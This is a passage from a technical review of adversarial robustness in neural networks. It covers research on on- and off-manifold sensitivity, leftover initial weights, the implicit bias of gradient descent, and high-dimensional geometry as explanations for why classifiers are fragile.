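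With little or no regularisation, the networks were less robust off the manifold than on it. As robust training became stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant, until the networks were more robust off the manifold than on it. At still higher strengths, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. The pattern held across the different training methods, and it matches the prediction that only on-manifold robustness reduces accuracy.

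Srinivas and colleagues divide the results into three regimes:

| Regime | Off-manifold sensitivity | On-manifold sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High | Normal | High |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Below on-manifold | Normal | High |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Low | Low |

Srinivas and colleagues named the middle regime in reference to their theorem, because its networks behave most like the Bayes optimal classifier, the best classifier possible. These networks' input gradients were also the most similar to those of a diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove noise from images. They measured this similarity with LPIPS, an automatic score of how alike two images look. They conclude that a model should not be more robust than the Bayes optimal classifier, and criticise standard robustness benchmarks for not distinguishing on-manifold from off-manifold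 perturbations.

The result for unregularised networks supports the opposing view, because fitting the data did not by itself make them insensitive to off-manifold changes. In this comparison, equal sensitivity to on- and off-manifold directions corresponds to an off-manifold share of about 96%, the same as for a gradient pointing in a random direction. The gradients of the unregularised networks, which measure sensitivity to small perturbations, had an even larger off-manifold share.

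The same conversion qualifies the result for the Bayes-aligned networks. When off-manifold sensitivity first drops below on-manifold sensitivity, the off-manifold share is still close to 96%. The share falls below half only when an on-manifold step moves the output about 4.8 times as far as an off-manifold step of the same length (the square root of 23, because there are 23 off-manifold directions for each on-manifold one). The experiment is good evidence that robust training reduces off-manifold sensitivity first, but weaker evidence that the gradient ends up mostly in the tangent space.

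Off-manifold sensitivity also fell gradually. If the networks could remove the off-manifold part of their gradients without affecting their fit to the data, any positive penalty would eventually remove it, as in ridge regression. The networks trained for 200 passes through the data, which may have been too few to remove it. In the linear case, leftover weights shrink at a rate proportional to λ, so under a weak penalty much of their size remains when training stops. Some directions outside the estimated tangent space may also contain real variation in the images, in which case removing sensitivity to them would affect the fit. A third possibility is that the networks cannot adjust the on-manifold and off-manifold parts of their gradients separately. The measurements do not distinguish between these explanations.

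A second experiment tested robustness to a distractor. Srinivas and colleagues made 56 × 28 pixel images that contained an MNIST digit and the letter "A", with the letter placed at random above or below the digit. They then added noise to only the digit or only the letter. A ResNet18 with standard training was more robust to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this relative difference was much larger with adversarial training. Both networks had learned to rely mainly on the digit. However, the letter varied only in position, so the test does not show that the networks would ignore a distractor with as much natural variety as the background of a photograph.

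Srinivas and colleagues present the off-manifold robustness of robustly trained networks as a hypothesis. They say they have no rigorous explanation of why robust training produces it, but suggest that their argument about the split penalty could become a proof under simplifying assumptions about the model. They also had no Bayes optimal classifier for real images, so they used the diffusion model's gradients in place of that classifier's.

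### When the label depends on only a few directions

Proofs are available for a related problem, in which the label depends on the input only through a few directions u₁, …, uₖ:

y = g(u₁·x, …, uₖ·x), possibly with added noise

Statisticians call this a multi-index model, or a single-index model if k = 1. The span of u₁, …, uₖ is the relevant subspace, and it need not resemble the data subspace P. For example, the inputs can vary equally in a thousand directions while the label depends on only one. Principal component analysis cannot find the relevant direction in this case, because it uses only the variation in the inputs. The other 999 directions are distractors, so a network that learns to ignore them does more than off-manifold robustness requires.

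Mousavi-Hosseini, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD*, prove that a two-layer network can learn to ignore irrelevant directions. The inputs are Gaussian, with independent coordinates of unit variance. Stochastic gradient descent trains only the inner weights, with weight decay and a fresh example at every step. The inner weight vectors then converge to the relevant subspace. Each neuron depends on x only through wₖ·x, so once the weight vectors lie in that subspace, the network ignores perturbations of any size orthogonal to it, at every input.

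The proof relies on Stein's lemma. If x is standard Gaussian and h is a smooth function, the average of h(x)x equals the average of ∇h(x). For squared error, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to one neuron's inner weights has the form of an average of h(x)x, where h is the prediction error times the outer weight and the slope of the activation function. By the lemma, this gradient equals the average of ∇h(x), which contains only sums of the network's own weight vectors, from differentiating its output and the activation slope, and sums of u₁, …, uₖ, from differentiating the label.

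The label therefore never pulls a weight vector out of the relevant subspace. Let W_⊥ be the matrix of the weight vectors' parts orthogonal to that subspace. A gradient step of size η on the expected loss, with weight decay of strength λ, changes it to

W_⊥ − η(H + λI)W_⊥

where H is a matrix that depends on the current weights. If λ is large enough to make every eigenvalue of H + λI positive, W_⊥ shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step. With one random example per step, noise keeps pushing the weights out again. With suitable step sizes, the leftover part per neuron after T steps in d dimensions is at most of order √(d/T), so halving this bound takes four times as many examples.

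Weight decay is necessary because the outputs of several neurons can cancel. For example, if two neurons without an activation function have outer weights 1 and −1, and their inner weight vectors contain the same irrelevant component v, then v cancels in the output. Fitting the data therefore does not remove v, but any positive weight decay does. With ReLU neurons, such components cancel only where both neurons are active, and elsewhere they make the network sensitive to v. In an illustration with 1,000 ReLU neurons and two input coordinates, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues show that the weight vectors collapse onto the relevant line with weight decay but not without it.

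The theorem requires strong weight decay. In a ReLU network with m neurons, outer weights of at most 1/m and a loss whose slope is at most 1, λ must exceed about 0.97/m. Under the same conditions, the gradient of the loss with respect to a neuron's weight vector has norm at most about 0.8/m. The decay term is therefore larger than the loss gradient when the weight vector has length one, which is about its length at the start of training. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues list the strong decay as a limitation, along with the Gaussian inputs and the fixed outer layer. The Gaussian assumption also rules out suppressor variables, since every direction in the input is independent of every orthogonal one.

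### Extra linear layers

With few examples and a weak penalty, weight decay in a two-layer network does not always favour functions of few directions. Parkinson, Ongie and Willett (2023), in *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models*, give an example with three training points in the plane. The target is 0 at the origin and 1 at the points (cos φ, sin φ) and (−cos φ, sin φ), for some angle φ below 30 degrees. The function |x₁|/cos φ fits all three points and ignores x₂. But among the two-layer networks that fit the data exactly, the one with the smallest squared weights is

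[x₁ cos φ + x₂ sin φ]₊ + [−x₁ cos φ + x₂ sin φ]₊

which is sensitive to both coordinates. After the best rescaling of inner against outer weights, its cost is 2, compared with 2/cos φ for the function that ignores x₂.

Parkinson and colleagues show that adding linear layers before the ReLU neurons changes this preference. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix and applies no activation function. Stacking several of them is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix W, their product, so the network can compute exactly the same functions as before. Weight decay has a different effect, though, because it now acts on each factor separately. The singular values of W measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of a set of orthogonal directions. The smallest sum of squared weights that produces a singular value s from p matrices is p·s^(2/p), which is reached when each matrix contributes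 the p-th root of s. Apart from the factor p, weight decay on p matrices therefore penalises the sum of s^(2/p) over the singular values.

Two matrices illustrate the effect. One has singular values 1 and 1, so it acts equally on two directions. The other has the same sum of squares, but its singular values are √2 and 0, so it acts on only one direction.

| Extra linear layers | Penalty with two directions | Penalty with one direction |
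|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.19 |
| 7 | 2 | 1.09 |

As the number of layers grows, the penalty approaches a count of the directions that W uses. Parkinson and colleagues prove that the smallest penalty needed to represent a function likewise approaches the number of directions in which the function varies. In the three-point example, with enough extra layers, the network with the smallest penalty is nearly insensitive to one direction of the plane. Unlike the theorem for Gaussian inputs, this result doesn't require the true label to depend on only a few directions.

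That generality has a drawback, because for any finite set of distinct training points, some function of a single direction fits them all. If the true label depends on two directions, too many linear layers can make the smallest-norm network that fits the data ignore one of them. A network can gain robustness this way by discarding information it needs, as in the excessive regime on CIFAR-10. Parkinson and colleagues did not see this in their experiments, which used at most nine layers in total.

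In those experiments the inputs had 20 coordinates and the label depended on one, two or five directions. Parkinson and colleagues used separate validation data to choose the number of layers and the strength of weight decay, and compared the results with two-layer networks tuned in the same way. The networks with extra linear layers needed fewer examples to predict well, both on new inputs from the training range and on inputs from a range twice as wide. Their sensitivity to the least important directions was often many orders of magnitude smaller. With slightly noisy labels, the number of directions in which their sensitivity exceeded a small threshold was almost always exactly right.

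The theory describes networks at or near the lowest possible cost but does not show that gradient descent reaches them. It also does not extend to networks with several ReLU layers. When Parkinson and colleagues added ReLU layers instead of linear ones, the networks did not come to vary in fewer directions or predict better. This limits how much the theory can explain about ResNet18, which has many nonlinear layers.

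### Whether the relevant directions are best for robustness

*Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, ignoring irrelevant directions does not make a model worse at resisting attacks, which could in principle happen if those directions helped to counteract a perturbation. Resistance is measured by the average squared error after an adversary moves each input in the most damaging way, by a Euclidean distance of at most ε. The result requires the relevant coordinates and the label to be jointly independent of all the other coordinates.

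Under this condition, averaging any predictor f's output over the irrelevant coordinates gives a new predictor h that depends only on the relevant ones. The mean squared error of h under attack is no larger than that of f. For a given label and given relevant coordinates, the worst perturbation against h can lie entirely in the relevant subspace, because h ignores everything else. If the adversary applies the same perturbation to f, the average of f's output over the irrelevant coordinates is, by independence, exactly h's output. The mean squared error of a varying prediction is at least the squared error of its mean, so f does no better than h against this perturbation, and the worst perturbation against f may increase its error further.

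The independence condition is essential. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues show this with correlated Gaussian inputs and a label u·x. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the best linear predictor against the adversary has the ridge-like weights (Σ + cI)⁻¹Σu, where c depends on the attack size ε. In the suppressor example with x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where s and n have unit variance, the label s depends only on the direction (1, −1). For c = 1 the best weights are (0.4, −0.2), which also respond to movement along the orthogonal direction (1, 1). Here the label is noise-free, and c stays at zero, with best weights (1, −1), until ε exceeds about 0.5. Against stronger attacks, the best predictor no longer ignores the irrelevant direction.

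The result also fails when an adversary can change every coordinate by up to a fixed amount, a common way to define attacks on images. Each weight of the best linear predictor then moves towards zero by the same amount, which generally changes the direction of the weight vector.

When the conditions hold, robust learning is hardly more difficult than ordinary learning. Standard training can find the relevant subspace, and adversarial training is then needed only for the network's outer weights. The number of extra examples this takes does not depend on the input dimension.

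Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues tried this procedure in simulations with 100 neurons, 100 Gaussian input coordinates and a label that depended on one direction. They compared it with adversarial training of all the weights from a random start. Starting the inner weights at either the true direction or the weights found by standard training gave considerably lower error under attack. The comparison covers only small networks and averages three runs, but it suggests that adversarial training from scratch may not find the best directions for robustness, even with a fresh batch of examples at every step.

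## The case that standard training leaves networks fragile off the data subspace

The networks that became insensitive to off-manifold or irrelevant directions were all trained with some form of regularisation, such as a gradient penalty, adversarial examples or strong weight decay. Melamed and colleagues proved that two-layer networks trained without such regularisation are fragile in directions orthogonal to the data subspace P.

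### Weights that training never changes

Their network has m ReLU neurons and no biases:

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ[wᵢ·x]₊

The sign of f(x) is the predicted class. Each outer weight aᵢ is set at random to 1/√m or −1/√m, and gradient descent trains only the inner weight vectors wᵢ. Their coordinates start as independent Gaussians with variance 1/d, a standard choice, where d is the ambient dimension. Training uses the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), with labels y of 1 or −1. The subspace P has dimension d − ℓ, so ℓ directions are orthogonal to the data. There can be any number of training points, anywhere in P.

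For a training input x, the derivative of f(x) with respect to wᵢ is aᵢx if neuron i is active and zero otherwise. The gradient of the loss on x is this derivative times a number, so it is a multiple of x. The full gradient is a sum of these multiples, and every training input lies in P, so a gradient step cannot move wᵢ in any direction orthogonal to P. The part of wᵢ in P⊥, written ŵᵢ, therefore keeps its random starting value however long training lasts.

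As an example, suppose the inputs have two coordinates and the second is zero throughout the training data. Leaving out the factor 1/√m, a trained network might be

f(x) = [2x₁ + 0.5x₂]₊ − [0.5x₁ − 0.8x₂]₊

where the weights on x₂, 0.5 and −0.8, are left over from the random start. At (1, 0) the output is 1.5. Lowering x₂ to −1.2 changes it to 1.4 − 1.46 = −0.06, which flips the predicted class, although nothing in the data suggests that x₂ matters.

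This agrees with the result for linear models, where fitting the data also leaves the component of the weights in P⊥ unchanged, and the model is insensitive to P⊥ only if that component is penalised or starts at zero. A network cannot start with all its inner weights at zero, because neurons with the same outer weight would then receive identical updates, or none, and stay identical. It needs random initial weights to make its neurons differ, and these have a component in P⊥ unless it is removed, which requires knowing P.

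Earlier proofs showed that small adversarial perturbations exist for networks with entirely random weights. Melamed and colleagues point out that properties of random networks need not carry over to trained ones. Their own argument does apply to trained networks, because the part of the trained network in P⊥ is still random.

### How large the leftover gradient is

Let x₀ be any point in P, and let k be the number of neurons that are active there. The off-manifold part of the input gradient at x₀ is the sum of aᵢŵᵢ over those k neurons. Melamed and colleagues prove that its length is at least

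√(kℓ/(2md))

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the random start. The bound depends on k/m, the fraction of neurons that are active, and ℓ/d, the fraction of directions that are orthogonal to the data.

The formula comes from adding up random vectors. Each coordinate of aᵢŵᵢ has variance 1/(md), so each coordinate of the sum over k neurons has variance k/(md), and the squared length over ℓ coordinates averages kℓ/(md). The squared length of a Gaussian vector with many coordinates is rarely far from its average, and the 2 in the bound allows for it being only half its average. This calculation requires ŵᵢ to be independent of which neurons are active, which holds because ŵᵢ·x = 0 for every x in P, so ŵᵢ affects neither training nor whether neuron i is active at x₀. The calculation also treats P⊥ as the span of ℓ coordinate axes, which loses no generality because Gaussian starting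 weights have no preferred direction and gradient descent on rotated data produces rotated weights.

For MNIST images reduced to 32 principal components, d = 784 and ℓ = 752. With half the neurons active, the bound is √(0.5 × 752/(2 × 784)) ≈ 0.49 for a network of any width. It fails with probability at most e^(−47), and the typical length is about 0.69.

Whether a gradient of 0.49 is large depends on the sizes of the inputs and outputs. If the input coordinates are around 1 in size, an input has length about √784 = 28. By a linear estimate, a step of length 6 off the subspace would then bring an output of 3 to zero. As d grows with k/m and ℓ/d fixed, input length grows as √d, while the bound on the gradient stays the same. Outputs also stay small, because the logistic loss is nearly flat at large outputs. Melamed and colleagues estimate that training for a realistic number of steps effectively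 stops by the time the smallest correct output reaches about (log d)². Comparing this with the input length is only informative for very large d. At d = 784, (log d)² is about 44, which is more than the input length of 28, so for small images the conclusion depends on the outputs that a network actually reaches.

### One direction that flips many decisions

A large gradient does not guarantee that a small perturbation will flip the decision, because neurons switch on and off as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, using a direction that avoids this problem:

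v = (sum of ŵᵢ over neurons with aᵢ < 0) − (sum of ŵᵢ over neurons with aᵢ > 0)

Adding a large enough multiple of v flips a positive decision, and subtracting one flips a negative decision.

To see why, take an input with a positive output and a neuron with a negative outer weight. Since v contains ŵᵢ itself, moving along v raises the neuron's input at a rate of about ŵᵢ·ŵᵢ ≈ ℓ/d. The other m − 1 vectors in v are random and nearly orthogonal to ŵᵢ, so together they contribute only about √(ℓm)/d, with either sign. If ℓ is sufficiently larger than m, the first term dominates, so the inputs of all the negative neurons rise and, by the same reasoning, the inputs of all the positive neurons fall. Both changes can only lower the output. Moving along the input gradient isn't guaranteed to lower it, because the gradient includes only the active neurons, and the move might switch on others that push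 the output back up.

The direction v does not depend on x₀, so a single direction works for every point in P at which at least one opposing neuron is active. An opposing neuron is one whose outer weight has the opposite sign to f(x₀). If k′ of them are active, the perturbation has length at most

8√2 × |f(x₀)| × (m/k′) × √(d/ℓ)

When P⊥ contains a constant fraction of all directions and the active opposing neurons are a constant fraction of all neurons, the perturbation's length is a constant times the output. The perturbation can then be much shorter than the input, whose length grows as √d.

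The proof requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d). With d = 784 and ℓ = 752, the right-hand side is 567 for three neurons and 906 for four, so the theorem covers networks of at most three neurons. Its constants are also loose. With three neurons, one of them active and opposing, the bound is about 35 times the output, so even for an output of 1 it exceeds the typical input length of 28. Melamed and colleagues regard the width condition as a limitation of their proof technique. The theorem shows how the necessary perturbation scales in high dimensions, but evidence for networks of ordinary width must come from experiments.

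### Smaller starting weights and L2 regularisation

Since the problem comes from ŵᵢ, Melamed and colleagues propose two ways to shrink it. The first is to reduce the initialisation scale. If the starting weights have standard deviation β instead of 1/√d, the off-manifold gradient has length at most

β√(2kℓ/m)

with the same high probability as before. In the MNIST example the standard β is 1/28, and the bound is 0.98, so the true length lies between 0.49 and 0.98. Melamed and colleagues suggest β = 1/(d√2), which in this example means dividing the standard starting weights by about 40. The gradient is then no longer than 1/√d, or 0.036, so changing the output by 1 takes a step about as long as the input itself.

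The second remedy is L2 regularisation, which adds ½λ times the squared length of the inner weights to the loss. At each step of size η, the penalty multiplies ŵᵢ by 1 − ηλ, and nothing else acts on it. After T steps it has shrunk by a factor of (1 − ηλ)^T, where T is an exponent, and the bound becomes

(1 − ηλ)^T × √(2kℓ/(md))

This is the same exponential decay that Krogh and Hertz found for w_⊥ in a linear model. In the example, ŵᵢ must shrink about 40-fold to bring the gradient back down to 1/√d. This requires ηλT to be about 3.7, which ordinary training schedules may or may not reach.

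Shrinking ŵᵢ makes the network more robust to large perturbations as well as small ones. A perturbation u in P⊥ affects neuron i only through ŵᵢ·u. If every ŵᵢ is half as large, the network responds to u exactly as it previously responded to u/2, so the decision boundary is twice as far away in every direction orthogonal to P. The outputs on P do not change. In practice, both remedies also affect the weights within P. A smaller initialisation scale reduces their starting values, and L2 regularisation keeps pulling them towards zero during training.

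*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) describes a similar effect in graph convolutional networks, which classify linked items such as papers that cite one another. The paper's theoretical upper bound on the damage an attack can do rises with the size of the initial weights, and experiments on two citation datasets matched this prediction. However, the result concerns the overall size of the weights rather than their component orthogonal to the data.

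### Experiments with data in a subspace

Melamed and colleagues first used datasets small enough to plot. One had seven points evenly spaced on the line from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). They trained a two-layer network with 100 neurons on it, this time including biases and training both layers. After standard training, a fairly small step at right angles to the line was enough to cross the decision boundary. Dividing the starting weights by 3 moved the boundary much further away, as did L2 regularisation with λ = 0.005. A five-layer network behaved similarly, which suggests the effect is not limited to two layers.

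They also trained networks on 25 points in a flat grid in three-dimensional space. With 400 neurons, both remedies made the boundary almost perpendicular to the plane of the data, so the network's output barely depended on the third coordinate. A version with 4,000 neurons showed a weaker effect. Its grid lay at height 0.5, so the points span the whole space and the theorems do not strictly apply. In this case, training can change each neuron's weight on the third coordinate, and that weight acts as an extra bias.

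In two larger experiments, Melamed and colleagues measured how far an attack had to move an input. One used random points from a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space, and the other used MNIST reduced to 32 principal components. They trained three-layer networks after dividing the first layer's starting weights by various factors. They then attacked 200 random points with projected gradient descent, which searches for a damaging perturbation in many small steps. Some attacks were restricted to the data subspace, some to P⊥, and the rest were unrestricted.

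Smaller starting weights made the networks more robust to attacks in P⊥ and to unrestricted attacks, but had almost no effect on robustness to attacks within the data subspace, P. The improvement against unrestricted attacks shows that those attacks had relied on directions orthogonal to the data. However, a network cannot be more robust to unrestricted attacks than to attacks within P, because an unrestricted attack can always use P.

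### How fragility depends on the dimension gap

Haldar and colleagues argue that leftover starting weights stop mattering once training converges, and so are not the main cause of off-manifold fragility. Under the logistic loss, the weights within P keep growing without limit, while the orthogonal weights ŵᵢ stay the same. Haldar and colleagues describe the orthogonal weights as converging to zero, but only their share of the total does. This process is very slow, because the slope of the loss falls exponentially as outputs grow. Doubling the weights within P doubles the distance to the boundary in P⊥, but it also doubles the outputs, and reaching an output of 10 takes roughly e⁵, or 150, times as long as reaching 5. Haldar and colleagues accept that the starting weights still matter in practice, because training is always finite.

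In their own model, off-manifold fragility remains even after training has converged. The data form K clusters, each with its own label. Each cluster is a flat patch with p intrinsic dimensions in a d-dimensional space, so the dimension gap is ℓ = d − p. The patches are parallel, but each has its own random offset, with standard deviation τ in every coordinate. Since the offset reveals the cluster and therefore the label, training builds the offsets into the weights. An attacker can exploit this by moving an input orthogonally to its patch.

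This mechanism differs from the one Melamed and colleagues describe. The offsets are part of the training inputs, so they lie in the span of the data. "Off-manifold" here means orthogonal to the patches, and such directions can still lie in the data subspace P. Neither the argument about untrained weights nor the theorem about ridge regression covers them.

Haldar and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network trained to convergence classifies new points from the clusters correctly with high probability. They also prove that perturbations of the following sizes are enough to flip its decisions, up to constant factors, where c is the fraction of clusters in the smaller class:

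| Perturbation | Euclidean length | Largest change to any coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Off-manifold | p/(c√(Kℓτ²)) | p√(2 log 2ℓ)/(cℓτ) |
| On-manifold | √p/(c√(K(2 + τ²))) | (√p + τ√(2 log 2p))/(c(2 + τ²)) |

The quantity √(ℓτ²) is roughly the length of an offset's off-manifold part. If this length stays fixed as the gap grows, the off-manifold Euclidean bound also stays fixed. The assumptions also limit τ² to the order of p/d, so this bound is never of smaller order than the on-manifold one. The theorem therefore does not show that off-manifold attacks need less Euclidean length. The gap has a clearer effect on individual coordinates. A perturbation of fixed length spread over more pixels changes each pixel less, so the largest change to any pixel needed off the manifold tends to zero as the gap grows, while the on-manifold bound does not.

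Image data is far from meeting the theorem's assumptions. For two clusters, the off-manifold part of the offsets must be longer than about 53, and the intrinsic dimension must be at least of the order of that length squared, which is in the thousands. Estimates of the intrinsic dimension of common image datasets are mostly in the tens.

Haldar and colleagues ran experiments that are closer to practice. In simulations with 100 intrinsic dimensions, raising the ambient dimension made unrestricted attacks rely more on off-manifold directions. With the ambient dimension fixed at 2,000, networks were more robust when the data had more intrinsic dimensions. Smaller starting weights and weight decay helped only slightly, in contrast to the results of Melamed and colleagues. This difference makes sense because the simulated offsets carried information about the label, so training itself gave the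 networks off-manifold weights.

Haldar and colleagues also added grey borders of different widths to MNIST images. A border increases the ambient dimension without adding information or changing the distances between images. Convolutional networks trained on images with wider borders were easier to fool. The Euclidean length of the perturbation needed to fool them fell at first and then levelled off, as the theory predicts. Attacks that could change every pixel by a fixed amount also became more effective, but this is weaker evidence, since extra pixels allow a larger total change.

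In a further test, networks learned to tell dogs from churches in photographs at three resolutions, from 64 × 64 to 320 × 320 pixels. The estimated intrinsic dimension of the images hardly changed with resolution, and all the networks reached about 99% accuracy, but those trained at higher resolution were more vulnerable to attacks that could change each pixel by up to a fixed amount. The wider gap between intrinsic dimension and number of pixels may not be the only reason, because a convolutional filter of fixed size covers a smaller part of a larger picture, so resolution also affects which patterns the network can detect.

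Haldar and colleagues suggest that adversarial training works because the perturbed copies of the data extend in every direction, which closes the dimension gap. By the same logic, removing redundant dimensions before training should help. But Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) note in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* that reducing the data with principal component analysis does not make models more robust in practice. The dimension gap therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

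### Fragility from the bias of gradient descent

Networks can be fragile even when there is no direction orthogonal to the data. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, trace this to the solution that gradient descent selects. They consider two-layer ReLU networks with biases, trained on the logistic or exponential loss with infinitesimally small steps. Once such a network classifies all the training data correctly, its weights keep growing, but their direction converges to a solution of the problem

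minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training input

where θ contains all the weights and biases. (Strictly, the limit satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum and may not be the minimum itself.) This preference for small weights is called an implicit bias, because it arises without any explicit penalty. In a linear model it leads to the boundary that is furthest from the data, which is also the most robust one. In a two-layer network, the smallest weights can put the boundary close to the data.

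Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with d training inputs of length √d, one along each coordinate axis. Half are labelled 1 and half −1. Two networks each have one neuron per input, and each neuron's outer weight is its input's label. In the first network, neuron i has inner weights 2xᵢ/d and bias −1. In the second, it has inner weights xᵢ/d and no bias. Both networks output exactly the right label on every training input.

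In the first network, each neuron is active only near its own input, so flipping a decision takes a perturbation of length at least √d/2, which is 14 for d = 784. The second network has smaller weights, so it does better on the minimisation problem. However, every training input lies exactly on the threshold of all the other neurons, so a small step can switch on many of them at once. For an input with label 1, adding 4/√d to each coordinate that belongs to the opposite class activates d/2 opposing neurons. Each lowers the output by 4/d, which takes it from 1 to −1. This perturbation has length 2√2, about 2.8, for any d.

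The general theorem concerns n training inputs of length √d that are nearly orthogonal to one another, with n at most about d/3 and smaller still if the inputs overlap more. For any network to which training can converge, there is a vector

z = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

with some η > 0, that flips the decision on every training input. Subtracting z flips the inputs labelled 1, and adding it flips those labelled −1. If the two classes are of similar size, the length of z is at most of order √(d/n). Vardi and colleagues also prove that some network classifies the same data correctly and resists all perturbations up to a length proportional to √d. The fragility is therefore a result of how gradient descent chooses among networks, since the data and the architecture allow a robust solution.

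The vector z is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it lies in the data subspace, whereas the direction v of Melamed and colleagues is orthogonal to it. In the limit that Vardi and colleagues study, each neuron's inner weights are also a weighted sum of training inputs. The network's output therefore does not depend on the input's component in P⊥, but the network is still fragile. Starting from smaller weights does not remove this fragility, because the result holds for every starting point from which training succeeds.

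The two mechanisms also differ in whether an attack on one network should work on another. Since z depends only on the training data, the same vector fools every two-layer network that training might produce. Vardi and colleagues connect this with the known tendency of adversarial perturbations to often transfer between networks. The direction v comes from the random starting weights, so in high dimensions two networks with independent starts have nearly orthogonal v. Leftover starting weights therefore cannot explain transfer on their own.

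The theorem applies only to training inputs and covers relatively few of them, but experiments suggest that the effect is broader. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random points in 100 to 1,000 dimensions, with up to d^1.5 examples, or about 32,000 for d = 1,000. They built z from the examples whose outputs were within 10% of the smallest. These examples made up at least 92% of each training set, and a perturbation along z much shorter than √d flipped the decision on all of them. Changing the number of neurons from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference. However, the networks were unusual because their training labels were random, so there was no pattern to learn, and training continued until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, far past the usual stopping point.

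*Feature Averaging* (2024) studies how a similar problem develops during training when the data form clusters. Gradient descent tends to make a neuron's weights an average of several cluster centres, although the network would be more robust with a separate neuron for each cluster. An attacker can exploit these averages with small perturbations, even though the training inputs determine them.

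## The case that fragility lies on the manifold as well

The perturbation that Vardi and colleagues construct lies in the data subspace, so a network can be fragile even if its output does not depend on P⊥ at all. Other researchers have found adversarial perturbations along the data manifold. These perturbations limit how much robustness a model can gain by losing its off-manifold sensitivity.

### Attacks on and off a known manifold

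Checking whether a perturbed image has left the manifold requires knowing where the manifold is. Stutz and colleagues therefore made a dataset, FONTS, whose manifold they knew exactly. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random by a differentiable program. For EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CelebA (photographs of faces), they trained a generative model for each class. Each model turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image.

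They attacked convolutional networks in two ways. Regular attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On-manifold attacks changed the latent code and used the generator to produce a new image from it. An on-manifold adversarial example counts only if its original class is still the most likely one, which is why each class had its own generator.

Regular attacks left the manifold almost at right angles. On FONTS, the point on the manifold closest to an adversarial image was almost always the original image. Stutz and colleagues explain that if a well-trained network's loss is constant along the manifold near an image, the gradient of the loss has no component in the tangent space, so an attack that follows the gradient has to leave the manifold. However, the attack would leave the manifold even if the off-manifold gradient were tiny, so its direction does not rule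 out errors on the manifold a little further from the image.

On-manifold attacks did find errors, but these were harder to find and usually required larger changes to the image, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8. Stutz and colleagues also varied the amount of training data from 250 to 40,000 images. With more data, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together, while the success rate of regular attacks barely changed. They conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation, because an on-manifold adversarial example is an ordinary test error that an attacker has searched for. The result for regular attacks resembles the linear case, where no amount of data in P changes the weights in P⊥.

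### Rare errors close to every point

A model can have a very low test error and still make errors close to almost every input. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, of radius 1 and 1.3. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points to tell which sphere a point lies on, and it made no errors on 20 million new points. They then searched for errors with an attack that returned to the sphere after every step. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

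Gilmer and colleagues explain this with a theorem that holds for any model. If a model misclassifies a fraction μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where Φ⁻¹(q) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability q. The average distance is greatest when all the errors form a single cap around a pole. But each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so nearly the whole sphere lies close to the equator, and even a small cap has to reach almost that far. With n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Doubling it requires an error rate of about 1 in 600,000.

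Unlike image data, each sphere has only one off-manifold direction at any point, because it has 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space. The experiment shows that fragility does not require a large gap between these two dimensions, but it does not show how much a larger gap adds. The result also depends on a high intrinsic dimension. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack eventually found no errors, and most estimates of the intrinsic dimension of common image datasets are in the tens.

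On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of images and lies at an average distance of 6.59. For a real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to errors was 1.3. The geometry of MNIST therefore allows networks about five times as robust at a similar error rate.

Fragility is avoidable even on the spheres. A simpler network with squared activations learned a perfect boundary with unlimited training data. With a million examples, it learned an ellipsoid that was wrong along most of its 500 axes, although these mistakes averaged out for a typical point. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) presents a method, based on the distances between points, that classifies natural and adversarial points almost perfectly after training on a modest amount of data.

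*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) recounts later theorems proving that, under certain conditions, every classifier has adversarial examples. One theorem applies when the input space is a unit hypercube and the density of each class has a fixed upper bound. Data on a low-dimensional manifold violate the density bound, because all their probability lies in a set of zero volume.

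### Perturbations that contain real patterns

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that adversarial perturbations exploit patterns that predict the label. They define a feature as any function of the input, and call it useful if it correlates with the label. A useful feature is robust if the correlation holds even when an adversary changes each input within a set limit, and non-robust otherwise. A faint texture could be non-robust, since a small perturbation can reverse it.

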